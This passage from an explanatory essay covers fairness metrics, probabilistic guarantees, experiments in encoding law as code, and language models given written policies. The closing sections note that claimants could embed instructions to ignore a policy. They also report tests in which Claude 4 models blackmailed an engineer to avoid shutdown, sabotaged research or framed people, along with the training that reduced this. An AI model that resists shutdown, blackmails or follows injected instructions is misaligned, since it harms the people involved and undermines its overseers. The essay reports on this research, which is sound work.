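for every pair of claimants x and y, where d(x, y) measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how different they are for the purposes of the decision. Two claimants who don't differ at all in any relevant way must have exactly the same chance of refusal.

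Once somebody has defined d, this condition is an exact specification that a designer can build a model to meet. But the definition determines how the model can treat the two mothers with €11,200 each, one of whom holds €3,000 for her daughter. If d depends only on bank balances, then d = 0, and the condition *requires* the model to treat them alike. If d also depends on whose money it is, the model may pay one and refuse the other. Choosing d means deciding which differences between people are legally relevant, so the designer still has to interpret the law and write down a rule, in this case about similarity.

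### Equal shares of each group

Policymakers more often want equality between groups. The simplest version is equal refusal rates, known as statistical parity. Kroll and colleagues describe a method by Richard Zemel and others that builds this parity into the data. The method replaces each person with one of a small number of typical cases, so that members of both groups have the same chance of being assigned to each case. A later model given only the typical cases can't distinguish the groups, so it can't favour one, whatever it learns.

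That is an unusually robust property, but parity alone does not prevent discrimination. A company could invite the same share of minority and majority applicants to interview while deliberately choosing unqualified people from the minority. It would then hire almost none of them and could use the results to justify its low opinion of other minority applicants.

A natural improvement is to require equal error rates, so that innocent people face the same risk of false accusation whatever their group. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score meant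 the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group reoffended.

Both were right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they could hardly have failed to be. Four quantities describe how a high-risk label performs in a group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those labelled high-risk who reoffend.
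- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score labels high-risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score catches (1 − FNR)pN of them. For every PPV correct labels there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of false alarms is (1 − FNR)pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's equation:

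FPR = (p/(1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV)/PPV) × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the equation forces their false positive rates apart. With a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, a thousand defendants from each of two groups might look like this:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 350 | 210 |
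| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 150 | 90 |
| PPV | 350/500 = 0.70 | 210/300 = 0.70 |
| FPR | 150/500 = 0.30 | 90/700 ≈ 0.13 |

An innocent member of the first group is more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as an innocent member of the second, although the label is equally reliable for both groups.

A designer can equalise the false positive rates at 0.13 and keep the PPV at 0.7, but only by labelling far fewer people in the first group high-risk. The equation then gives an FNR of 0.7 for that group, so the score would miss 70 per cent of its reoffenders, compared with 30 per cent in the second group. The designer could instead set both error rates to 0.3 in each group. The PPV in the second group then falls to 0.5, which gives judges who know this a reason to take a high-risk label less seriously for defendants in that group.

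In the Florida data that ProPublica used, which covered 6,150 defendants after filtering, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

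Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that 40 per cent of the people in each group with a score of 0.4 turn out to be positive cases. The other two require that positive cases have the same average score in both groups, and that negative cases do too.

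The core of the argument takes only a few lines. Let x be the average score of negative cases and y that of positive cases, the same in both groups. In a group with base rate p, the average score overall is (1 − p)x + py. Calibration makes this average equal to p, so

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

If the equation holds for two different values of p strictly between 0 and 1, then x must be 0 and y must be 1, which means the score is always right. Without perfect prediction, the three conditions can hold together only when the base rates are equal. Relaxing the conditions slightly helps little, because Kleinberg and colleagues also show that nearly satisfying all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

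Each fairness property is achievable separately, so neither theorem rules out certifying one. If a statute named one of them, an engineer would know what to aim for. But a statute that only forbids discrimination doesn't specify whether innocent people must face equal risks or a label must mean the same for everyone, and a system that satisfies one reading will usually violate the other. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

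### A fair model can still be a bad one

Error rates also depend on what the agency counts as an error. Kleinberg and colleagues define recidivism as future arrest, because courts have data on arrests and not on crimes. Police do not arrest people evenly. According to figures cited by Kroll and colleagues, 83 per cent of the people New York police stopped and frisked between 2004 and 2012 were black or Hispanic, while those groups made up 52 per cent of the city's residents. A model trained on such records partly reflects where the police were looking. Even if its designer equalised every error rate in the data, the model could still treat innocent people very unequally.

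A model can also pass several fairness checks and still be plainly unlawful, because it can be equally wrong about everybody. For example, a program that refuses 20 per cent of claims at random has the same refusal, false positive and false negative rates in every group, apart from chance.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) thinks something like this happens in hiring. Vendors advertise that their screening software has passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders test whether the software predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind a candidate in a video interview, one product scored the otherwise identical video much higher. Narayanan concludes that fairness measures are useful for diagnosing whether the wider system discriminates, but that designers should never treat them as constraints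 to satisfy.

This seems too strict, because it would rule out certifying any chosen properties, including the fairness targets that designers in Amsterdam and at Meta have tried in working systems. A limit on the gap in refusal rates does some good if the agency also checks that the refusals are correct, and a designer who ignores the gap during training may have no good way to close it later. But Kroll and colleagues accept that no "bright-line rules" allow a designer to guarantee that a learned model complies with discrimination law, and they don't think such rules should exist. They therefore answer the objection by securing certain properties of a model and leaving courts to decide afterwards whether the model was lawful.

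### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Whether a program ignores a given attribute depends only on the program. Its refusal rate also depends on who applies, so the best available assurance about future claimants is a probabilistic bound on that rate.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, designed learning methods that come with such a bound. They call them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines a measure g of bad behaviour, where anything above zero is unacceptable. For the benefits agency, g could be the gap between two groups' refusal rates minus 0.02. The method must satisfy

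Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the training data, a is the learning method, a(D) is the model it produces, and δ is the risk of failure that the user will accept.

The method splits the data in two. It uses one part to choose a single model that predicts accurately and looks likely to meet the limit. It then tests that model on the other part, which had no influence on the choice. If the test shows with enough confidence that the model meets the limit, the method returns it. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

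UMass' *AI Safety*, a web page about the method, explains why its designers settled for high probability. No finite amount of data can rule out every possibility of harm, so a method that required certainty could never act.

Thomas and colleagues tested the Seldonian method on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their first grades at university from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a difference of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian method kept the difference within 0.05 at roughly 95 per cent confidence. In a second test, which used five definitions of fairness, it reliably enforced all five, while two other methods designed for fairness each violated at least one. In a third test, which set insulin doses for a simulated diabetic, a standard method often made dangerously low blood sugar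 more common, even though its designers had penalised it for doing so, while the Seldonian method never did so in 200 trials.

These are good results, and the paper is careful to present them as a proof of principle. It also says that the framework can't prevent bad behaviour that the user never thought of. The guarantee is easy to misread, too. The probability refers to the draw of the training data. With δ = 0.05, up to one training run in twenty may return a model that breaks the limit, and the agency will have no way of telling from the certificate whether it has that one. An agency that retrained every week on fresh data would take this risk 52 times a year. If the runs were independent and each failed 5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one bad model in a year would be

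1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93 per cent.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) points out that a method that always returned "No Solution Found" would trivially satisfy the guarantee, since the mathematics counts that result as fair. The paper therefore adds the condition that the chance of returning a fair model must approach one as the data grow, provided that a fair model exists. When the method returns no solution, the agency still has to decide a million claims. An early version of the framework, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), suggests going back to the previous procedure, but the guarantee does not imply that the previous procedure was fair.

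### How many cases a bound needs

The safety test can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If n independent cases each end in refusal or payment, then

P(true rate ≥ observed rate + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

To be 95 per cent confident that a group's true refusal rate is less than two percentage points above the observed one, the agency sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and t to 0.02:

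n = ln(20) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 3,745.

Getting the observed rate to within two points of the true rate, in either direction, takes about 4,612 cases. Raising the confidence in the upper limit from 95 to 99.9 per cent increases the number of cases needed from 3,745 to about 8,635. Extra precision requires a larger increase, since halving the margin to one point takes four times as many cases.

A large agency can manage these numbers, but they apply to each group separately. If only 400 claimants belong to a small minority, the same formula gives a margin of more than six points, so the agency can promise very little to the people who may need the promise most. Error rates are even harder to bound. To bound the share of entitled parents whom the model refuses, the agency needs thousands of parents it knows were entitled, and someone has to investigate their claims to establish that.

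*Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) extends the approach from single models to condensed versions of the data that other models can use. It also allows "No Solution Found", because with little data and strict limits it may be impossible for any useful method to give the required assurance.

All of these bounds concern averages. They would let the agency tell group B that its refusal rate is within two points of group A's, but they don't show whether the mother with €11,200 should have been paid.

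### When the claimants change

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that future cases come from the same population as the tested ones. Hildebrandt observes that nobody can train a model on future data, so machine learning has to assume that the future will resemble the past, and considers this assumption false. Distribution shift violates the inequality's assumption, so the inequality no longer gives any reason to believe its bound.

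A model might refuse 5 per cent of claims from employees and 30 per cent from the self-employed, whose incomes are harder to check. A recession might then push many people, particularly in group B, out of jobs and into self-employment.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed before the recession | 10% | 12% |
| Refusal rate before | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Self-employed after the recession | 20% | 40% |
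| Refusal rate after | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The gap was half a point when the agency certified the model, and it is now five points. Nobody has changed the model, and the original calculation was correct.

Models can cause such shifts themselves. If claimants learn that frequent changes of address raise the score, some will stop reporting them. Reported address changes will then predict fraud less well, and honest claimants who still report them will suffer. Hildebrandt connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation in economics that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to influence it.

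If at most a fraction γ of a group's claims come from a new population, the group's refusal rate can change by at most γ, so an agency could add γ to its bound in advance. This is a weak answer to the problem. In the recession above, nearly a third of group B's claims are of a new kind, so the agency would have had to add about 32 percentage points, and no agency could have known that number beforehand.

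Recent work puts more weight on procedure. Albiston and colleagues report that traditional safety certification, in which people inspect code, works poorly for AI systems that keep changing and don't follow deterministic rules. They describe a self-driving car that stopped for a pedestrian, then hit and dragged the pedestrian while trying to pull over. Engineers had added the pulling over because cars had been stopping in the road and blocking traffic. As one possible solution, they mention predetermined change control plans, which American, Canadian and British medical regulators set out in 2023. The developer agrees in advance which changes it may make and how it will assess them, and the plan helps determine when the system needs a new certificate.

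A benefits agency could adopt something similar and recheck its refusal rates continually. It would detect the recession's effect on them, though perhaps not soon. If group B makes 100 claims a week, collecting 3,745 new cases takes about 37 weeks. A large jump in the rates would show up earlier, but by then the model would already have refused people.

Monitoring can also miss mistakes, because an agency that refuses a suspicious claim may never learn whether it was honest. Kroll and colleagues recommend adding some randomness to decisions. An employer whose model predicts that women will perform badly could occasionally hire people the model would reject and see how they do. The agency could likewise pay a random sample of the claims it would otherwise refuse, and investigate them.

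A proof about the written savings rule would survive the recession unchanged, which is why the objection about statistics is strongest here.

### What a clean test record allows

An agency might prefer to test the model's decisions without examining how it works inside. If n random tests produce no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, where ε is the violation rate. This gives ε ≈ ln(20)/n, and ln(20) is about 3. The earlier calculation used this rule to show that 3,000 tests without an error left room for an error rate of 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 wrong decisions in a million.

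One error in the 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or nearly 1,600 wrong decisions in a million. To lower the limit to one in a million, the agency would need three million tests with no errors. Someone who knows the law has to mark every test. At twenty minutes each, that would take a million hours, or the work of about 600 people for a year, which is longer than they would need to decide the claims themselves.

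The rule of three applies to written rules as well, but engineers can verify a written rule instead of relying on tests.

### Human officials are statistical too

Defenders of learned models have a good answer to much of this, which is that nobody can prove a caseworker will comply either. Nobody can inspect the rule in a caseworker's head, and it may change from one day to the next. The asylum judges who admitted 5 and 88 per cent of comparable applicants were not applying the same rule. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their theorem holds however people arrive at the scores, so a panel of human experts faces the same conflict between kinds of fairness.

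The law tolerates some human error. Civil courts decide facts on the balance of probabilities, accepting that they will sometimes be wrong, and the AI Act requires risk to be acceptable, not zero. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 3 per cent of claims and a model wrongly refuses 1 per cent, it seems perverse to reject the model for making any errors at all.

The chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* in *Fairness and Machine Learning* rejects the argument that humans are black boxes too. Models mostly replace bureaucracies, which constrain officials with rules, files, reasons and appeals because individuals are inscrutable and biased. A model that takes over an official's work may remove these protections. The chapter also distinguishes between decisions that are arbitrary because similar cases are treated differently and decisions that are arbitrary because they lack a good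 reason. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent but still arbitrary, because shoe colour is no reason to pick anyone. Automation makes decisions more consistent, but it doesn't ensure that there are good reasons for them.

Courts are also less tolerant of error than the argument implies. A court may accept a procedure that is sometimes wrong, but not a result that somebody has shown to be wrong. The mother can win her appeal even if the agency rarely makes mistakes.

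Who the errors affect also matters. In a million claims, the model would wrongly refuse 10,000 (1 per cent) and caseworkers 30,000 (3 per cent). But nearly all of the model's wrongful refusals may fall on parents who hold money for their children, and it will refuse the same parents again next year. The caseworkers' mistakes are probably more scattered, and a parent wrongly refused by one caseworker has a fair chance with the next. An agency with these figures would still have a strong reason to use the model, provided that a caseworker decides claims involving a child's money.

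## Experiments in which people turn law into code

An engineer can prove that a written rule meets its specification for every applicant, but people have to write the specification first. Since 2013, researchers have run several experiments in which different people turn the same piece of law into code. The experiments were small and most participants were students, but they provide quantitative evidence on a step that legal theorists have mostly discussed through examples.

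### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Speed limits are among the most exact laws, because both the speed and the limit are numbers and the driver's intent doesn't matter. In 2013, Hartzog and colleagues, a law professor and three academics from the US military academy at West Point, tested whether a speed limit is exact enough for a computer.

Four academics took speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and made a second file with the speed limits along the route. They then gave third-year computer science students two weeks to write software that would find the violations and issue mock tickets, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The 52 programmers each worked alone, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog. For the same hour-long drive, some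 programs issued no tickets, and the strictest issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

Some invented readings show how sensible programmers can end up so far apart. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and the car records its speed once a second:

49, 51, 52, 51, 50, 49, 53, 56, 54, 50

| How the program counts offences | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 50 | 6 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 50 | 2 |
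| Every unbroken stretch above 55 | 1 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 60 | 0 |

An engineer could verify any of these programs against its own specification. But if the sensor took two readings a second instead of one, the first program would issue the same driver about twice as many tickets. An officer with a speed gun doesn't follow a car continuously, so the people who wrote speeding laws had little reason to say where one offence ends and the next begins.

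The tolerance in the last two rows is also a choice. Most police officers ignore the first 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit, according to Ars Technica. Some tolerance is reasonable because the test car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit. Designers of working systems make such choices too, and often give red-light cameras a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

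The range across all 52 programs overstates how much programmers disagree, because they worked from three different sets of instructions. Hartzog and colleagues asked one group to implement "the letter of the law" and another its intent, which made some of the spread inevitable. They gave a third group a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and an oral briefing on it. They conclude that such programs can vary widely unless the legislature or the police take precautions, such as drafting a specification and testing the software rigorously.

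No court has ruled on that commute, so nobody knows how many tickets the driver deserved. The experiment therefore shows that at least one program was wrong, but not which. It also left out the officials who would normally check such software before anyone was fined. A police force would surely notice a program that issued one driver hundreds of tickets in an hour, but it might not notice one that issued three where a court would have allowed two.

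The programmers said no when the researchers asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. One would have agreed if she could build in a secret exception for herself, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

### Three lawyers and a copyright statute

Unlike the West Point students, the three research assistants in an Australian experiment had legal training. In late 2020, they spent two weeks encoding parts of the country's Copyright Act. In the first week, they encoded four exceptions to copyright, including those for research or study and for parody or satire. In the second, they encoded the sections on what copyright covers and how people infringe it. Each coder worked alone for up to seven and a half hours a week in Turnip, a programming language that implements defeasible deontic logic.

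A Turnip coder first defines "atoms", which are statements that can be true or false, such as "is a person", and then connects them with rules. The team compared the coders two at a time, using the formula

similarity = number of atoms they share / average number of atoms they wrote.

If one coder wrote 40 atoms, another wrote 60, and 20 were the same, the similarity would be 20/50, or 40 per cent. The team compared the rules in the same way.

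At the start of the second week, the three coders met for two hours and agreed on names for the main atoms. Later the team cleaned up the files from both weeks by hand, standardising capital letters and tenses, removing words such as "the", and repairing rules that would not run.

| Average similarity between coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
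| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The zero doesn't mean that the three lawyers disagreed about everything, because the formula compares pieces of text. In the first week, a tidy-up alone raised the similarity of the atoms from 4 to 40 per cent. Coders can also express the same law in different ways. One may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule, while another writes one rule for A and one for B. The two versions always give the same result, but the formula doesn't count them as a match.

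Rules are also less likely to match than atoms, because every atom in a rule has to match. If each atom matched with a probability of 85 per cent, independently of the others, a rule containing six atoms would match with a probability of

0.85⁶ ≈ 38 per cent,

which is about what the team found.

The improvement in the second week is hard to interpret. Once the coders had a shared list of names, they would almost certainly use more of the same ones. They also encoded different sections of the Act in the two weeks, and the study had no comparison group that skipped the meeting. With only three coders, the percentages are weak evidence of how far other lawyers would agree.

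The differences in meaning are more instructive. Technical validation, the team's term for checking that code obeys the conventions of its language, can't detect them, so the team added a process called legal alignment, which follows the way Australian courts read statutes. The coder reads the words of a section, then the rest of the Act, and then considers what Parliament was trying to achieve. If the meaning is still unclear, the coder turns to the courts' standard presumptions about legal language. The coder writes the rule only after these steps, and then tests it, for instance against decided cases.

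The Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether someone has used a work fairly for research or study. The word "shall" creates a duty to consider these matters, but one of the three coders wrote them as ordinary facts. Another coder treated "research or study" as a single atom, although an Australian court had considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study. Code can run without errors even when it contains readings like these.

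The coders couldn't turn some provisions into code. The exception for news reporting may depend on whether there was "sufficient acknowledgment" of the work, which depends on the facts of each case. Another section says that the matters a court must consider "include" three items, so there may be others. The coders marked terms like these with an asterisk to show that a person would have to interpret them. The program therefore can't decide a case involving such a term until someone has done the hardest part, which is interpreting it.

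The team did not measure how many misreadings legal alignment caught or missed, and it ran only preliminary tests on a few court cases. More tests would help, but they could not prove the code right. Under Australia's constitution, only the courts can settle what a statute means, and they can do so only in a real dispute, so an agency can't ask a judge to approve its code before using it.

### What happened when a lawyer joined the programmer

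In *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), part of the participants' task had an undisputed right answer. This makes the experiment especially useful, because it can measure how often people get the law wrong as well as how often they differ from each other.

Escher and colleagues gave 15 teams an excerpt from American bankruptcy law, which lists debts that people still have to repay after going bankrupt. The excerpt covered debts from fraud, family support such as alimony, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Each team built a small web application that asked about a person's situation and predicted whether the law applied. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, who were advanced students or recent graduates with some industry experience. The other six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Every team finished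 before the five-hour limit.

Lawyers agree that each type of debt has to be considered separately. Only two of the 15 applications did this correctly, one by a pair of computer scientists and one by a mixed team. Some of the others worked roughly like this:

```
if the user owes child support:
    say that the debt must be repaid, and stop
if the user has a student loan:
    ask about undue hardship
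```

A father who owes child support and has a student loan would never learn that he might be able to get rid of the loan. Several teams made another mistake, concluding that people could get rid of debts from fraud by taking out a student loan. One programmer said this "doesn't seem right" but thought it was the correct reading of the text.

A handful of tests could have exposed these errors. A user either has a debt from fraud or doesn't, and either owes family support or doesn't. The user may also have no student loan, a loan that would cause undue hardship, or a loan that would not. That makes

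2 × 2 × 3 = 12

kinds of user, and anyone could try them all in a few minutes. Every team did test its application. But a tester has to know what the right answer is, and a programmer who has misunderstood the statute will expect the same wrong answer that the program gives. The law students were better placed to notice mistakes, yet in three of the six mixed teams they took no part in testing.

Most of the law students seem to have understood the structure of the law but failed to explain it to their partners, the programmers. They typically provided an outline or a flowchart, which often left out what the program should do for somebody with several debts. The programmers treated this document as definitive. When one law student noticed that an application was skipping to the wrong question, the programmer blamed the list of questions, and the team changed nothing. In the mixed team that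 succeeded, the law student asked how the program's files fitted together, discussed the statute with the programmer several times, and finally wrote the design in a form close to code.

"Undue hardship" caused a different problem, because even judges disagree about what it means. Most federal appeals courts require debtors to prove that they could not maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying the loan, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Two others weigh all the circumstances instead. None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six simply asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship. Two copied a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns employers, and one left hardship out, so its application treated every student loan as one that could not be cancelled in bankruptcy.

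All six law students saw the problem, but five of their mixed teams solved it by making the courts' tests stricter for debtors, because they wanted a clear line that a computer could apply. Many replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have released people above that line from their loans. One team asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or other basic necessities. Judges are more generous, and have said that debtors may have some small source of recreation, such as a television or a pet. The sixth team told users to consult a lawyer.

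The need for a clear line pushed all five teams' errors in the same direction, so the errors did not cancel out as random ones might. There was no sign that the teams wanted to be harsh. Five teams is a small sample, but the same thing could happen in a benefits agency. A programmer who asks for a definition of "hardship" that a computer can check will probably get an income threshold, and some people above it will still be in hardship.

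Escher and colleagues report that including a legal expert did not lower the error rate. That is true of these teams, but there were too few of them to show that lawyers don't help. With one success in six, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from less than 1 per cent to 64 per cent. The result does count against the idea that putting a lawyer on the team is enough to prevent errors.

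The computer scientists' confidence is also worrying. When asked whether court clerks with no legal training should use the applications to decide real cases, 15 of the 19 computer scientists said yes, and none of the six law students did. Two programmers who had discussed the law at length with their partners also said no, which suggests that close collaboration may at least teach people what their program can't do.

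An agency's developers have much more time than these students, and somebody usually reviews their work. Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long experience, such as the makers of tax software. They consider the experiment closer to the work of non-profits and hackathons, events where small teams build software in a few hours. But professional conditions aren't always better. Escher and colleagues cite research showing that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to lower their bids. The same research found that Colorado's benefits software asked food assistance applicants whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in none of the legal texts.

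Experienced companies also have to interpret the law. According to Robohub, law professor Harry Surden has pointed out that the tax software TurboTax involves many judgments that the IRS accepts more or less without question.

### Testing a translation against cases

Cristani and colleagues also had people encode laws after a training workshop, and measured how long the work took and how many errors they made. Their method has a promising safeguard. After turning the legal text into rules, the coder encodes some realistic cases, compares her own decision on each case with the computer's, and reviews the code if they differ. A team can repeat this until the number of errors falls below a level it considers acceptable.

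This method avoids the main weakness of the Australian measurements because it compares decisions rather than the wording of the code. For the same reason, its error rates can't be compared with the Australian percentages.

Test cases are a good way to find what a coder took for granted. Suppose a rule forbids running in a quiet area. A coder may think it too obvious to mention that somebody in a wheelchair doesn't run, but a computer can't take this into account unless it is coded as a rule. Testing the code on a case about a wheelchair user would reveal the omission.

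The method is much weaker against misreadings, because the coder herself decides what the right answer is. If she wrongly thinks a parent's savings include money held for a daughter, she will expect the program to refuse the claim, the program will refuse it, and the test will pass. The agency could instead ask a second lawyer, who hasn't seen the code, to decide the test cases. That would catch the mistake unless the second lawyer had misread the statute in the same way.

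Cristani and colleagues were mainly interested in planning. They report that they can forecast coding time well from the coder's knowledge of the law and of coding, the length of the text, and the length of the chain of cross-references the coder has to follow. These forecasts are useful to an agency, but they are not evidence that the translation will be correct.

The most encouraging demonstration comes from France, where the designers of Catala, a programming language for statutes, have a lawyer and a programmer work side by side. The pair take the statute a passage at a time and write the code for each passage directly beneath it. The lawyer can therefore object to a mistake at once, before it becomes hard to spot in a flowchart. When the designers applied Catala to French family benefits, they found a bug that the government's own developers had missed in the official software, which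 was already in use.

Catala's designers chose laws that amount to calculations and leave little room for interpretation. They also knew the language better than anyone else, and they did not have several pairs code the same statute to see whether the results agreed. Their work shows what a skilled pair can achieve with a suitable law, but not how often an ordinary pair would succeed.

Any agency could test its translation of a statute by having two teams code it separately and using a computer to compare their programs' decisions on millions of invented households. Every difference would point to a mistake by one of the teams or to a doubtful passage in the law. If each team had a 10 per cent chance of misreading a certain clause, and the errors were independent, both would misread it only 1 per cent of the time. But Escher and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the errors would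 be independent. Five of the six mixed teams made the hardship test too strict, so two such teams might well agree and both be wrong.

### Language models as translators

Turning law into code is slow. A skilled coder reportedly manages four or five pages of legal text a day, so a 300-page act would take one person 60 to 75 working days. Researchers have turned to language models for help. In *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2025) combined language models with Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can execute, to represent the rules of the Highway Code with autonomous vehicles in mind.

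Measuring a model's error rate requires a correct translation to compare its output with, and the experiments with people show that one is hard to find. In the first week of the Australian experiment, no two of the three lawyers wrote any rule the same way. A model that reproduced one lawyer's rules would therefore have scored 100 per cent against that lawyer and zero against the other two. Such a low score gives almost no information about whether the model translated the Act correctly.

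It makes more sense to score the decisions that the translated program reaches. This would be easy for the structure of the bankruptcy excerpt, because lawyers could write down the right answers for the 12 kinds of user and researchers could check whether a model's program matches them. For "undue hardship" itself, lawyers would have to decide many individual cases, and they would disagree about some. An error rate for a whole statute mixes these two kinds of question, so it depends heavily on how many of each the researchers include.

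Models do have one clear advantage over people, because they can produce extra translations cheaply. An agency could have models write twenty versions of the savings rule, run them all on the same invented households, and ask lawyers to review only the households where the versions disagree. This would probably find many slips, such as a program that refuses parents with exactly €10,000. It would be less reliable for finding misreadings of the rule, because models that learned from similar texts may make the same assumptions. If all twenty versions wrongly counted the daughter's €3,000 as her mother's savings, they would agree with each other and the lawyers would not review the case.

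## Experiments in which language models are given a written policy

An agency can also skip the translation into code, give a language model the statute, and let the model decide claims. The policy is then a text that the mother, her lawyer and a judge can all read, unlike the weight of 0.8 on changes of address. But the model is statistical, so an engineer can't prove that its decisions follow the text. The decisions may also be inconsistent, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. With the same guidance, a model might refuse a claim and pay an identical one the next day.

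### Instructions and training

The simplest way to give a model a policy is to put it in the system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's first message. An agency can rewrite this text overnight and publish it. But the claimant's messages also reach the model as text, and they may contain instructions, such as a request to ignore the savings limit.

The AI company OpenAI ranks instructions to deal with such conflicts, as its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. The Model Spec is a public document about how OpenAI's models should behave. Users and the developers who build on the models can override defaults, such as the model's tone, but not the hard rules, which include one against behaviour that could violate laws.

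Developers can also train a model on a policy, which changes its weights. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec and gives four reasons. Training may lag behind changes to the document, it can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations, like the image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. An agency that trained a model on its guidance would face the same problems, and the training could fall behind whenever the legislature changed the limit.

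### From a constitution to a trained model

Anthropic has written a constitution that describes how it wants its model Claude to think and behave. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how the company turned this document into training data. They wanted to correct a particular failure. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their most efficient method had six steps:

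1. They divided the constitution into small sections.
2. For each section, they generated situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute about AI-generated material.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed and improved the message, with some guidance on quality.
5. A model wrote a first reply under temporary instructions to follow the constitution.
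6. Claude reread the whole dialogue next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to match that section as closely as possible.

The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the finished dialogues, in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. The tests instead placed Claude in a dilemma of its own and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

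| Training data | Average rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 dialogues, similar to the tests, in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dialogues in which it also explains its values | about 3% |
| Advice dialogues from all six steps | about 1% |
| The same without step 4 | 2% |
| The same without step 6 | 19% |

Examples that included good reasons helped the model far more than thousands of examples of good behaviour alone, which helped surprisingly little. The advice dialogues matched the best result from dialogues that resembled the tests, using about one twenty-eighth as much text. An agency training a model on old claims might therefore do better with a few thousand well-reasoned decisions than with a million outcomes alone.

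Step 6 made the largest difference, and it also requires interpreting the policy. People wrote the constitution, but Claude decided what each section required in each dialogue. If Claude misread a section, the error would probably appear in every dialogue based on that section. The tests would detect this only if it led to blackmail or something similar, because they don't measure how well the model follows the rest of the constitution.

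Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. They warn that a model may memorise the constitution without acting on it.

OpenAI has tested its models on the whole of its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, wrote 596 short prompts that cover 225 clauses. In one, the developer tells the model to answer every message with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. The model complies only if it replies with exactly one haiku. Compliance ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 87 per cent.

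These percentages are rough. Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts describe everyday situations and don't include users trying to trick the model. GPT-5 Thinking also marked all the answers, including its own, and got the highest score. Its top score may be a coincidence, and people checked the marking guidance against sample answers, but its marking of its own answers was not independent.

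### Customer service with a rulebook

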